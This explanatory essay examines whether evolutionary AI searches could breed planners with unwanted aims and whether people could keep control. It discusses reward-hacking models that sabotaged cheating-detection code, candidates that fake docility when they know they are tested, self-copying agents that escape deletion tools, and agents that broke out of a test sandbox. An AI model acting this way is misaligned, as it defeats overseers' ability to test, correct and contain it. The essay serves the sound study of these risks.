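Selection is still acting on humans, and Bostrom notes that it now favours a direct desire to have many children. Suppose one person in a million carries a gene that strengthens this desire and leads to 10% more surviving children. The ratio of carriers to others then grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation, and carriers become half the population after about 145 generations, or 2,900 years. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes the general pattern, in which a slow outer test, such as death or reproduction, constrains a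 faster inner process that may be misguided. On a computer, 145 generations might take minutes. But selection corrects the optimiser's goals only if the search continues in the new circumstances and the optimiser does nothing irreversible in the meantime.

The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, questions whether evolution had a standard that humans could fail. Genes that make more copies of themselves simply become more common, so talk of what evolution "tried" to do may be gibberish. He suggests asking two questions instead: how well evolution broke reproduction down into simpler goals, and how well it made people pursue those goals. By that test, evolution did well on the second, since people do pursue food, sex and status, but failed on the first, because those goals no longer add up to reproduction.

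*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* argues that fitness was never a fixed target. Selection favours long fur in a cold place and short fur in a warm one, whereas people training an AI can reward the same thing throughout. If so, AI might match its criterion better than humans match theirs. A reply to the post objects that selection always favoured the rule "long fur if cold, otherwise short", and some animals follow such a rule. Both points seem right, so makers who use a constant criterion have some advantage over nature, though it helps them little if the criterion leaves out something they care about.

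### Pope's reply

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the human case provides almost no evidence about AI. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) addresses the fear that an AI's abilities will increase sharply while the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect this "sharp left turn" often point out that human abilities grew enormously within a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. Pope attributes that growth to how learning and selection interact.

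Nearly everything an animal learns disappears when it dies. Pope conservatively assumes that a brain makes two updates a second. Over a generation of 20 years, that is about 1.2 billion updates, after which natural selection makes a single slight adjustment to the genes. Humans began to keep more of what they learned when they developed culture and could teach their children. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of each generation's learning survived this way, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. Progress sped up because people could pass on what they learned, not because their brains suddenly became much better.

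Ordinary AI training has no such bottleneck. Developers put most of their computation into one large run, in which gradient descent keeps what the model has learned from one step to the next. They don't train millions of small learners and then delete them to make one small change to the design. Each new model starts from scratch, but it uses far more computation than the one before, so recovering all the earlier learning would not produce a comparable jump. Researchers have tried methods with an inner and an outer level of learning. One used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner level as in the outer level, but a later study got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner level's computation.

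For AI to repeat what happened to humans, Pope says, a developer would have to do three things:

1. Deliberately create an inner optimiser whose own learning signal doesn't mention what the developer wants.
2. Give it around a billion times as much optimisation power as the outer process.
3. Let it run with no supervision, limits or intervention from the outer process.

He compares this to a car company that fits landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other carmakers learn only not to use landmines.

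Pope also argues that people learn throughout their lives, so someone who grows up today has trained in a world that contains contraception. Ancestral and modern humans are, in his terms, different training runs. The usual story instead treats the ancestral world as the training and the modern world as the test, as if evolution had finished building the human mind before contraception arrived. An example from Bostrom's book illustrates Pope's point. In some species, a newly hatched chick becomes attached to whatever suitable moving object it sees on its first day. The tendency to become attached is genetic, but what it becomes attached to depends on experience. If one chick follows a hen and another follows a farmer, neither has changed its aims in a new environment.

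The point about separate runs weakens the analogy but doesn't remove it. Many people were adults when the contraceptive pill became available in the 1960s, and they used it to get what they already wanted. Pope could answer that they were still learning, but the pill mainly changed their options.

He doesn't rule out very fast progress. AI systems might speed up AI research, or they might seek out training data that gives them new abilities. He thinks the second is riskier, because a model gets its values mostly from its data. He expects today's methods of making models behave well to still work in both cases, with ordinary engineering to fix what breaks. The main exceptions are methods that depend on the internal structure of a particular model.

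Pope's critics say he asks too much of an analogy. They argue that humans show selecting for a result needn't produce a mind that wants it, and that this is a useful warning even if a search doesn't copy evolution's exact structure. The human example does show that a mismatch is possible, but Pope is right that the mechanism matters when estimating how likely or how large it would be.

### When the search really is evolution

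Pope objects to applying the lesson of human evolution to gradient descent. But an evolutionary search that breeds creatures able to learn could have the same structure as human evolution, so the lesson would apply without an analogy. Pope himself says that this structure makes the near-total mismatch between human values and genetic fitness easy to predict. For such a search, his reply therefore supports the worry he was arguing against.

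Whether a search has the structure depends on its design. The table compares human evolution with three searches described earlier.

| Search | Does a candidate learn during its life, and from what? | What happens to its learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Yes, from pleasure, pain and surprise, none of which refers to genetic fitness | Lost at death, until culture preserved some of it |
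| Crystal Nights, Kokotajlo's imagined world | Probably, from whatever drives evolve | Lost, unless offspring inherit trained parts of the brain |
| DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents | Yes, from internal rewards that selection adjusts | Copies of successful agents keep it |
| The Kempner Institute's grid worlds | No, the networks change only by mutation | There is nothing to lose |

Crystal Nights comes closest to Pope's conditions. If its creatures learned as people do and lived for 20 simulated years, they would go through about a billion steps of learning for each small change to their genomes. If offspring inherited some of that learning, as Kokotajlo suggested, less of it would be lost between generations. Abilities would then build up steadily from the start, making the sudden jump that Pope explains less likely.

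Passing learning on to the next generation could reduce the jump in ability, which depends mainly on how much learning each generation throws away. It wouldn't correct the creatures' aims, though, because that mismatch depends mainly on the first condition, that the creatures learn from signals that leave out what the makers want. Creatures could inherit their parents' unwanted aims along with their skills.

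The makers could instead put their own goal into the learning signal, for example by rewarding each creature during its life whenever it helped someone. This would give them an advantage over natural selection, which can't correct what an animal learns during its life. But they would again face the difficulty of writing down what they want. Bostrom also warns that a system which learns to maximise reward may look for ways to control the reward itself, once it understands the world well enough.

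### Does long reasoning bring the structure back?

Since Pope wrote, developers have trained language models to reason at length before answering, often rewarding only the final answer. This led some readers to ask whether his three conditions now hold. The model may try ideas, drop them and build on its own discoveries for thousands of steps before it receives any reward. If it is searching among plans, the reward for a correct answer does not specify which goals it should pursue along the way. The model also loses most of what it worked out once the problem is over.

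There are good reasons to think the resemblance is limited. Training can adjust a model according to what its reasoning contains, while natural selection can't write an animal's experiences into its genes. The model also keeps its parameters from one problem to the next, and these already represent a great deal about human values because it learned from human text. Finally, suppose a model writes 100,000 tokens before it gets a reward. Even if each token counted as a step of learning, that would be about 12,000 times fewer steps than the 1.2 billion updates in Pope's human generation.

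Some of these differences are choices developers could reverse. They might replace readable reasoning with a more effective internal code, which would make it much harder to reward or penalise particular thoughts. Longer tasks would also bring the numbers closer together. Reasoning models are therefore somewhat more like evolved learners than the models Pope had in mind, but they still have a source of human values that an evolutionary search from scratch would lack.

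### Unintended aims in trained models

Two experiments from 2025 show that training a language model to do one thing can change it in ways that nobody rewarded. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answering programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the trained model's answers were harmful or hostile to humans, compared with none of the original model's. For example, it said that AI should enslave people.

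For a comparison group, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Models trained on these examples did not become hostile. Because the code was the same in both cases, a test that examined only the code could not have distinguished the two kinds of training.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic used a setting closer to selection for a score. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that earned no reward. When they asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the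 work in 12% of attempts. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated.

Neither result carries over directly to creatures evolved from scratch. Both models were trained on vast amounts of human text, in which people who secretly plant faults or cheat often have other bad intentions. Training on one kind of bad behaviour probably brought out a whole character that the model had already learned from that text. A creature that evolved in a grid world would have no such character to bring out. Hostile answers to a questionnaire are also weaker evidence of a goal than sabotage is, and even sabotage in one attempt in eight hardly shows steady pursuit of a goal.

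The experiments are more relevant to searches that begin with a language model. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its model's parameters fixed, so selection couldn't have changed the model in this way. A search that retrained its model on the highest-scoring programs could change it in this way, particularly if some of those programs had cheated.

### Selecting for docility

If the makers want an obedient optimiser, they can make obedience part of the fitness criterion. *The Selfish Machine* argues that AI evolves more like a domesticated animal than a wild one, because people can select for traits such as docility, obedience and non-aggression. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* makes a similar comparison in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, and adds that a breeder shapes the environments in which the animals live. Humans were never selected for whether they would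 go on reproducing after the invention of contraception. A breeder could include something like contraception in the tests and keep only the candidates that still did what she wanted.

Such tests can distinguish any two aims that lead to different behaviour in a situation the breeder has thought of. They can also show that misbehaviour is rare. If a candidate obeys in all of 10,000 independent tests, the breeder can be 95% confident that it would disobey in fewer than about 0.03% of situations of the same kind. This is fairly strong evidence if the candidate has no idea that anyone is testing it.

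Passing tests is much weaker evidence of what a planner wants if the planner understands the tests. One candidate may obey because it wants to, and another to avoid being deleted. Suppose the sincere candidate always passes and the pretender fails 1% of tests. Then 100 passes in a row multiply the odds that a candidate is sincere by only 2.7. If the pretender fails only one test in 10,000, the same 100 passes raise those odds by just 1%. Stricter selection removes the careless pretenders first, so the ones that remain are harder to detect.

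Selecting for docility early might help. If a breeder starts before her creatures can plan, none of them can be faking docility yet, and later generations that can plan might inherit a real inclination to obey. But simple creatures can't represent much of what she wants, so the later planners may instead inherit a habit of staying near people or keeping still, which they could satisfy in ways she wouldn't like. If she waits until the creatures can understand her wishes, they may also understand why they should appear to share them.

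Safety training has already made a language model look better behaved than it was. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating model standard safety training based on ordinary conversations. It then behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked on tasks as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, which suggests that a breeder should test docility in as many kinds of situation as she can. She still can't test what a candidate would do with powers it doesn't yet have. Natural selection has a similar limit, because it can't act on differences that nothing in the environment can detect. Tigers' orange coats hide them well from deer, which can't easily tell orange from green, so selection by deer did nothing to make tigers hard for humans to see.

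## Could the people running the search keep control of it?

An evolved planner with unwanted aims can do harm only if it affects something outside the search. The people who run the search own the computer, choose the tests and decide what connects to the network, so they start with a large advantage. They could still lose control by releasing a dangerous candidate, leaving a gap in the test environment, or breeding programs that copy themselves onto other machines.

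### Ways out of the search

Release is the most ordinary of these routes, because people run searches to use the results. An engineer might load her best maze program into a delivery robot, and a company might sell the agent that scored highest on a coding test. Neither has to be obviously careless. They believe the program works because it scored well, and it then encounters situations that the tests didn't include.

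A gap in the test environment can let a candidate affect the world before anyone decides to release it. The test environment for the evolved radio circuits had such a gap, although the circuits only used it to receive signals. If a few candidates use a gap by chance and score better as a result, the search will keep them and refine whatever they did, even though none of them was looking for it.

Copying matters most in the ecosystem setting, where a program that finds more room for its copies does better by definition. Tierra's programs could write only in their own blocks of memory. A similar program on a networked computer would gain a lot from spreading to a second machine.

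*Robot Evolution*, an article on the ethics of breeding physical robots, adds that the robots may not need much intelligence to be dangerous. Robots as clever as an animal could do significant harm because they have bodies, and large numbers of simple ones might cooperate as ants and wasps do. This gives people running even small projects good reason to think about control, but a swarm of robots loose in a city would still be far from a civilisation-scale catastrophe.

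In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes two ways a very powerful search can go wrong, even if its makers regard it only as a tool. The solution it returns may not be what anyone wanted, or the search may go wrong earlier, while it is still running. If the software manages its own work intelligently, it has to plan which areas to explore, what data to collect and how to use its computing time. A plan that begins by seizing more computers and stopping people from interrupting the search could rank very highly, because it makes finding a solution more likely.

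An ordinary evolutionary search only repeats a fixed cycle of copying, altering and scoring candidates. It has no plans to rank, so any danger during the run comes from the candidates. But when a language model guides the search by reading the results so far and deciding what to try next, the search itself contains something that can plan.

### Selection without a search

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that selection will shape AI even if nobody sets up an evolutionary search. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He says AI products meet all three. A company that imitates a rival's successful design passes on its traits, so AI products needn't reproduce as animals do. In one of his examples, the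 web browser Chrome attracted users with its features, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems, by which he means systems that behave in ways that help them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid detection, so the less scrupulous agent will usually earn more, and other companies will copy it. Agents that are hard to switch off will also tend to outlast those that are easy to switch off. Hendrycks thinks competition will push companies to accept such agents and to check them less and less. This could happen quickly, because programs could go through millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime.

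Natural selection also produces cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that it would extend to people. Animals return favours when they expect to need each other again, and a far more capable AI would need little from us. Animals also make sacrifices for relatives who share their genes. AI systems may share a lot of code with each other, but they share none with humans.

The mathematics behind this argument is the Price equation, which describes how selection changes a trait in any population, biological or not. If copies inherit the trait exactly, the change in its average over one generation is:

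Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, a bar marks an average, and the covariance Cov(w, z) measures how much w and z vary together. Suppose half the agents in a population obey the law strictly (z = 0) and half break it when nobody is looking (z = 1). If the strict agents leave 1 copy each on average and the lawbreakers leave 1.02, the covariance is 0.005 and the average number of copies is 1.01, so the lawbreakers' share rises from 50% to about 50.5% in one generation.

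By the same equation, if people inspect the agents in every generation and delete 5% of the lawbreakers, each lawbreaker leaves about 0.97 copies on average and their share falls. Deleting 2% would cancel their advantage. Lewontin's conditions therefore aren't enough to show that selfishness will spread, because the result depends on what determines how many copies each agent leaves.

### Domesticated machines

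The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on this point. In *The Selfish Machine* they accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from having puppies. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks moves between two meanings of "natural selection". His definition covers any process that meets the three conditions, but his evidence that selection produces selfishness comes from blind selection in the wild.

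Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. In the most typical cases, changes are small, offspring inherit their traits from a few parents, and no one foresees the result. Technology is less typical because engineers can predict some effects of a change, replace a whole design at once, and borrow from rivals, so that one design can descend from many others. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is who does the selecting, since a breeder can produce tame animals even when the variation is random.

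| Population | Where changes come from | What decides which variants spread |
|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | Mutation and sexual recombination | Survival and reproduction |
| Dogs | Mutation and sexual recombination | Breeders |
| Commercial AI systems | Mostly engineers and training | Developers, customers and regulators |
| The Darwin Gödel Machine | Edits by a language model | Scores on coding tests that people chose |
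| Tierra | Copying errors | Success at copying inside one computer |
| AI agents copying themselves without permission | Copying errors or the agents' own edits | Success at spreading while people try to delete them |

In this scheme, an AI is "domesticated" if people control its reproduction, but it can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI to kill, just as some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness. AI systems "go feral" if they begin to copy themselves without supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that truly Darwinian competition among very intelligent systems would be a grave danger.

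Boudry and Friederich disagree with Hendrycks about whether commercial competition already comes close to that. Hendrycks points out that engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, whereas developers of language models have discovered some of their models' abilities only after release. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive markets. For example, security failures exposed by the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie helped to bankrupt the airline. They admit that AI's failures are harder to anticipate because it has far more uses than a reactor, and that its workings are more obscure. The comparison also works best where customers can see failures. Customers hear about plane crashes, but they would think an agent worked well if it broke rules without anyone noticing.

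### Breeding for intelligence

The biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels joined the dispute in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their breeder and ecosystem settings closely match Boudry and Friederich's domesticated and feral states. The three agree that the ecosystem setting is more dangerous, but they think AI development is moving towards it, and that even the breeder setting is less safe than the comparison with dogs suggests.

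Their main reason is that animal breeders mostly selected for traits unrelated to control, such as coat colour or the taste of milk. AI developers select for intelligence, and people can control other animals because they are more intelligent, so the developers' advantage shrinks as the selection succeeds.

Boudry replied in a commentary that the same journal published in July 2026. He had already made his case in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and on his blog. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he argues that greater ability doesn't bring a wish to dominate. Chess programs now far outplay the best grandmasters and are no harder to control than they were decades ago. He is also unconvinced by the argument that a system with almost any goal would have a reason to preserve itself, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up as "You can't fetch coffee if you're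 dead."

The chess example is weak evidence, because a chess program couldn't form plans about the people who control it even if it had a motive. *The Selfish Machine* itself notes that such a program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it, and that developers have strong incentives to build AI that understands both. A system that understands its own situation could form such plans, though Boudry may still be right that nothing would motivate it to.

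He is more convincing about the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues present as a step towards the ecosystem setting. The system is still a form of breeding, though an inventive one. People chose the coding tests, and the test scores largely decide which agents have offspring. The agents don't compete for space in the outside world.

The two sides also disagree about what happens when there are many breeders. In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues argue that once a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody controls its reproduction centrally, because hobbyists, platforms and criminals can all copy and alter it. Even if the original company selected for docility, later users may select for addictiveness or for skill at getting past filters. Boudry answers that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of breeders, who selected for many different traits.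 If a company breeds an addictive AI, he blames the company's greed, as he would with cigarettes.

Classifying such harm as human wrongdoing matters for predictions, though it doesn't reduce the harm, because breeders with different tastes are unlikely to produce one dominant type of selfish AI unless almost all of them reward the same trait. If most users want a model that gets past the same restrictions, for example, thousands of separate choices could together select strongly for evading control.

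### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who wrote *Evolvable AI*, published *Reply to Boudry* on 2 July 2026. They argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complicated evolved systems by their behaviour. Tests of behaviour can miss a catastrophic failure that happens very rarely, and a short calculation shows how much they can miss.

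If a system fails each independent test with probability p, its chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence, which is very close to 3/n. After passing a million tests, the system could therefore still fail about three times in a million uses, or 3,000 times a day if people used it a billion times a day.

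Showing that a failure probably won't happen at all takes many more tests than there will be uses. To keep the chance of any failure in a million uses below 5%, the failure rate has to be under about one in 20 million, and showing that takes about 60 million tests without a failure.

Three in a million is an upper limit on the failure rate, and the real rate may be zero. Most failures would also be minor. But the calculation holds only if the tests resemble later use, which they won't if the system gains new powers or can tell when someone is testing it. Failures may also happen together, because all copies of a program share its faults. An event that makes one copy fail may make a million fail, whereas a dog that turns on its owner doesn't make other dogs do the same.

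Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always worked like this. For thousands of years they chose dogs by appearance and behaviour without knowing any genetics. *The Selfish Machine* admits that such breeding sometimes went wrong, as when a dormant gene became active and made a potato variety poisonous. Farmers could survive these mistakes because each one was local and they could plant something else. The history of breeding is therefore good evidence that people can manage small failures, but much weaker evidence about a failure from which nobody recovers.

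Müller and colleagues argue that regulators should plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible, because experts disagree and the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm. Denmark and other countries suspended the AstraZeneca Covid vaccine for fear of blood clots, although Covid caused far more clots than the vaccine did. Boudry accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special caution. Both sides support the most urgent measure, a ban on releasing self-copying AI agents.

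### After an escape

Boudry finds it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, either by accident or because someone releases it on purpose. People's attempts to delete it would then become a new form of selection. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of *Evolvable AI*, Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever helps a system escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

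For example, suppose a self-copying program has a million copies, and 100 of them differ in a way that hides them from the standard removal tool. The tool deletes all the others, a success rate of 99.99%. If the survivors double in number every day, there will be a million copies again in about 13 days, and the tool won't work on any of them.

This can happen only if copies differ and pass on their differences. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so a program that merely duplicates itself produces too little variation for selection to act on. *The Selfish Machine* treats most computer viruses as marginal cases of evolution for this reason. An agent based on a language model could supply the variation by rewriting its own code. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to bacteria acquiring resistance genes from quite different bacteria. An AI might likewise find the code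 it needed on the internet instead of waiting for a useful copying error.

Boudry expects an arms race instead of a catastrophe. Hackers and defenders have fought over computer viruses for decades, and some viruses alter their own code, yet defenders have always caught up before a virus infected every computer. Parasites also rarely wipe out their hosts. He concedes that humans drove several large animal species to extinction, but says that feral AI would face domesticated AI built to hunt it.

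How reassuring this is depends on how quickly defenders can respond. If the defenders in the example had produced a second tool within three days, they would have faced only 800 resistant copies. Defenders have had time to respond to ordinary viruses because those viruses can't study the defence and plan a way round it. A population of capable planners might change faster than people could respond. Boudry accepts that a rogue AI improving itself that quickly could be an existential danger, but considers this scenario very implausible.

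According to the HUN-REN Centre's summary, a replicator doesn't need superior intelligence to be dangerous. The rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence, and an efficient self-copying system would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. Rabies does great harm to its victims, but it has never threatened humanity as a whole. The argument about resources is more relevant to catastrophe, but it holds only if the system can keep expanding while people try to cut off its power and computers.

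### Agents that left their tests

Some of the abilities that such an escape would require already exist. Müller and colleagues, in their answer to Boudry, report that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instructions, and that others have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they reached. They cite *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) and *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* (2026). They acknowledge that this copying is not yet a result of evolution, but think it makes a transition to the ecosystem setting possible.

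In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. A reader commenting on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* argued that the distinction between domesticated and feral AI no longer holds in such a case.

Developers trained these systems mostly on human text and by rewarding success at tasks, not by evolving a line of agents that competed to escape. Their behaviour is therefore no evidence that an evolutionary search would find a planner. It does make a later premise of the argument more plausible, that an optimiser would gain some means of affecting the outside world. The agents got out even though OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and so had good reason to isolate them well.

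The attack is consistent with Boudry's view that AI has narrow goals tied to its current task and no general drive for power. An agent might break into another company's computers only because that seemed to help with its test. But the break-in would do the company the same harm whatever the agent's motive, so narrow goals offer less protection than Boudry suggests.

An agent that copies itself once also hasn't started an evolving population. Its copies would have to survive, differ from each other, pass on their differences and copy themselves again, over many generations. Regulators who want to prevent this would need a way to tell how many of these conditions a system already meets.

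### Measuring how close a system is

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose such a check. They find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings useful but think regulators can't enforce it without measurable criteria. They say assessors should ask whether the whole system around a model contains a working cycle of evolution, as well as what the model can do. They list five properties to look for, which the table applies to two familiar systems.

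| Property | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Makes copies or new instances by itself | Yes | Partly: agents write their successors, but a fixed rule picks the parents |
| Passes changes on | Yes, in the programs' instructions | Yes, in the agents' code |
| Has a source of variation | Random copying errors | Edits by a language model |
| Is under selection pressure | Yes, for success at copying | Yes, for scores on coding tests |
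| Can reach the outside world | No | Not by design: it runs in isolation |

Tierra has had the first four properties since 1991 without endangering anyone. Its programs are too simple to do much and can't reach anything outside their own computer. A check for evolution is therefore useful only alongside a check of what the system can do, and Rana and Singh intend theirs to supplement existing assessments. Judging by the table, access to the outside world deserves the most attention, because it is the easiest of the five properties for people to withhold.

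Rana and Singh want developers of powerful agents to keep records of descent, covering the agents' instructions, memories, tools and parameter changes, so investigators can trace where a behaviour came from. They would also forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. Developers would have to run agents in isolation, log their riskier actions independently, and check before release that people can still shut them down in unfamiliar conditions. Every variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke.

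These rules would address most of the ways a system could get out of a search, but they are mainly prohibitions. Rana and Singh don't say how much variation would be too much, or how many generations too many. The rules also constrain only the developers who choose to follow them. *Evolvable AI* calls for people to keep complete, centralised control of AI reproduction, which is hard to do when anyone can already download the parameters of many models.

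### Control against creativity

Even a team that wants to follow strict rules would miss some discoveries by following them. Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether people can control the creativity of an open-ended search both productively and predictably. People run such a search to get results they couldn't have thought of themselves, so they can't write a complete list of the results it should avoid.

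A safety filter can also remove steps that the search needs. In Avida, some of the mutations that led to "equals" were harmful when they first appeared, and the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps low-scoring agents because their descendants may do better. Suppose a valuable result requires 20 new steps in a row, and a filter wrongly rejects one in ten harmless new steps. Only 12% of the routes to the result will get past the filter. If the team loosens it so that it wrongly rejects one in a hundred, 82% of the routes will get past, but more of the dangerous candidates probably will too.

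A strict filter may slow the search without stopping it, because the search can take other routes. The delay still matters to a company with competitors, and the pressure to loosen the filter will be greatest when the search seems close to a breakthrough.

The conflict is milder if the limits apply to what leaves the search. A team can let a sealed simulation produce anything, as long as it studies the products without releasing them. Some products are safe to release. For example, anyone can check that AlphaEvolve's method of multiplying matrices gives the right answer, and the method can't do anything else. It isn't possible to check an agent as completely, because what it does depends on the situations it meets. The team would therefore have the most trouble deciding when to release agents, which are what a search for general intelligence is meant to find.

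### An accident needs no steering

An open-ended search is so hard to direct that it would probably make a poor weapon. A weapon has to reach a chosen target at a chosen time, and self-copying programs might spread to their owner's computers as easily as to an enemy's. An attacker would do better with ordinary malicious software, whose behaviour its programmers understand.

But selection can produce results that nobody intended. Breeders who wanted food produced poisonous potatoes, and Bird and Layzell's circuits became radios without anyone directing them to. Boudry and Friederich say it is hard to rule out that human error will let AI go feral, or that someone will deliberately make machines compete for survival. They illustrate the deliberate version with a scenario from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army tries to breed the ultimate soldier. Millions of robots fight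 for control of a factory inside a huge wall, and the winners program its 3D printers to build their offspring. The army knows only that it wants robots that win. Nobody could properly steer such a weapons project, and if the wall failed, it would become an accident.

Lack of steering makes a catastrophe less likely in one way. Most undirected changes lead nowhere, and there is no particular reason to expect skill in dealing with the outside world from a search that never rewards it. A search is more worrying if people can direct it towards general intelligence but can't direct the aims of what it produces. They would be selecting for the ability to make and carry out plans in unfamiliar situations, which a planner would also need to get past their controls.
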